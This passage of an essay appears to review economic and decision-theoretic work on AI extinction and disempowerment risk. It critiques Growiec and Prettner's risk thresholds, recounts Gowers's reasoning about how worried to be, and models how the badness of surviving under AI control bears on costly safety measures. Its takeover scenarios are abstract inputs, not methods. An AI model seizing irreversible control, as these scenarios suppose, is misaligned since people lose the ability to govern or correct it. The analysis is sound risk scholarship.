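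With θ at 1.5, and with benefits counting 3% less for each year of delay, the planner accepts the gamble only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With θ at 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. One passage of the paper gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but its tables and summary support 0.28%.

These thresholds also depend on a less visible assumption, that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. The paper's tables can be reproduced only with that figure, which looks more like an income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At that level, with θ at 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible benefit, so faster growth can add almost nothing. The last column shows what the same formulas give if people consume 20 times the minimum.

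| Aversion to risk (θ) | Highest acceptable risk in the paper | Highest acceptable risk at 20 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 2.7% |

A planner who would reject a 1% risk in the paper's main case would accept it after this change. More cautious planners still accept much less risk, but the 0.28% figure is too sensitive to this change to be quoted as the economically acceptable level of risk.

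Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption increases eightfold in about seven years. People who gave up seven-eighths of it would be back at today's level by then and would keep getting richer. If consumption starts at 20 times subsistence, the planner would still give up 73%.

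The model calculates what complete safety would be worth, but it does not estimate how much safety any amount of money would buy. Its results therefore do not quite establish the economists' conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety, although that conclusion may well be true. If another $100 billion of research reduced the risk by almost nothing, the planner's willingness to pay for complete safety would not justify the spending.

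The model is also hard to apply to disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner define doom to include permanent disempowerment, but their calculations treat it as extinction. Their best future also begins with an AI takeover that they expect to be irreversible. Under Dung's definition, humanity has lost control in that future too, however rich everyone becomes. In one of their illustrative scenarios, the chance of takeover is 80% but the chance of doom is only 15%. In the remaining 65%, people are disempowered but doing very well, which the planner counts as the best possible result.

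### Gowers tries to decide how worried to be

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes trying to make up his mind without a model. Jacob Tsimerman announced on receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and later asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers writes that he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk.

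He had avoided the subject partly because he was afraid of what he might conclude. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He found that his objections were the ones everybody thinks of first. People who study the risk have long had replies to them, and others have responded to those replies. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

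Joining the panel was a robust choice, since it required little of him and seems reasonable whether the risk is 1% or 30%. He supports Tsimerman's project by arguing that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, which makes it attractive to someone so uncertain, but it does assume that the risk is at least 0.1%. The mathematicians would have to remove one part in 300 of a 30% risk, but half of a 0.2% risk.

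### Whether disempowerment makes the decision easier

Gowers's calculation counts lives, so it gives no weight to a future in which AI takes control and everyone survives. Using the probability of disempowerment instead would include that future and give a higher figure, perhaps high enough to settle whether an expensive measure is worthwhile. But people would then have to judge how bad it would be to lose control and survive.

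Suppose two people agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of taking control permanently while leaving people alive. They are considering the expensive measure from the earlier table, with the cost now expressed as 1% of the loss from extinction, and they expect it to reduce both risks by a quarter. If surviving without control is v times as bad as extinction, the measure is worth buying when

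1% + 10% × v > 4%, which means v > 0.3.

Someone who thinks living under AI would be 40% as bad as extinction should buy the measure, but someone who thinks it would be 20% as bad should not. They disagree about how bad that outcome would be, not about AI itself, so no amount of evidence about the technology will resolve their disagreement.

This dispute remains when people estimate only extinction, but they are less likely to notice it. Ignoring survival without control sets v at zero, which is a strong opinion about values. Extinction also raises its own disputes. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. For extinction, he notes, what is exposed could include every life until the sun burns out. He also asks which outcomes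 could possibly be "similarly bad", a phrase used by Samuel Marks of Anthropic. A government that worries about disempowerment should be able to answer by saying whether it fears mass suffering, the end of self-government or something else.

Many decisions do not depend on v. The cheap measure is worth taking even if v is zero, because a 1% chance of extinction is well above its threshold of 0.04%. The dispute over values matters mainly for expensive measures such as a long pause, when the risk of extinction alone is too small to justify them.

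People who cannot decide how much they would mind losing control to AI still have a reason to keep it for now, because they could hand it over later but could not undo a permanent loss. This argument is strongest when waiting does little harm. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases will count the deaths during a delay against waiting, and may still need an estimate of the risk to decide.
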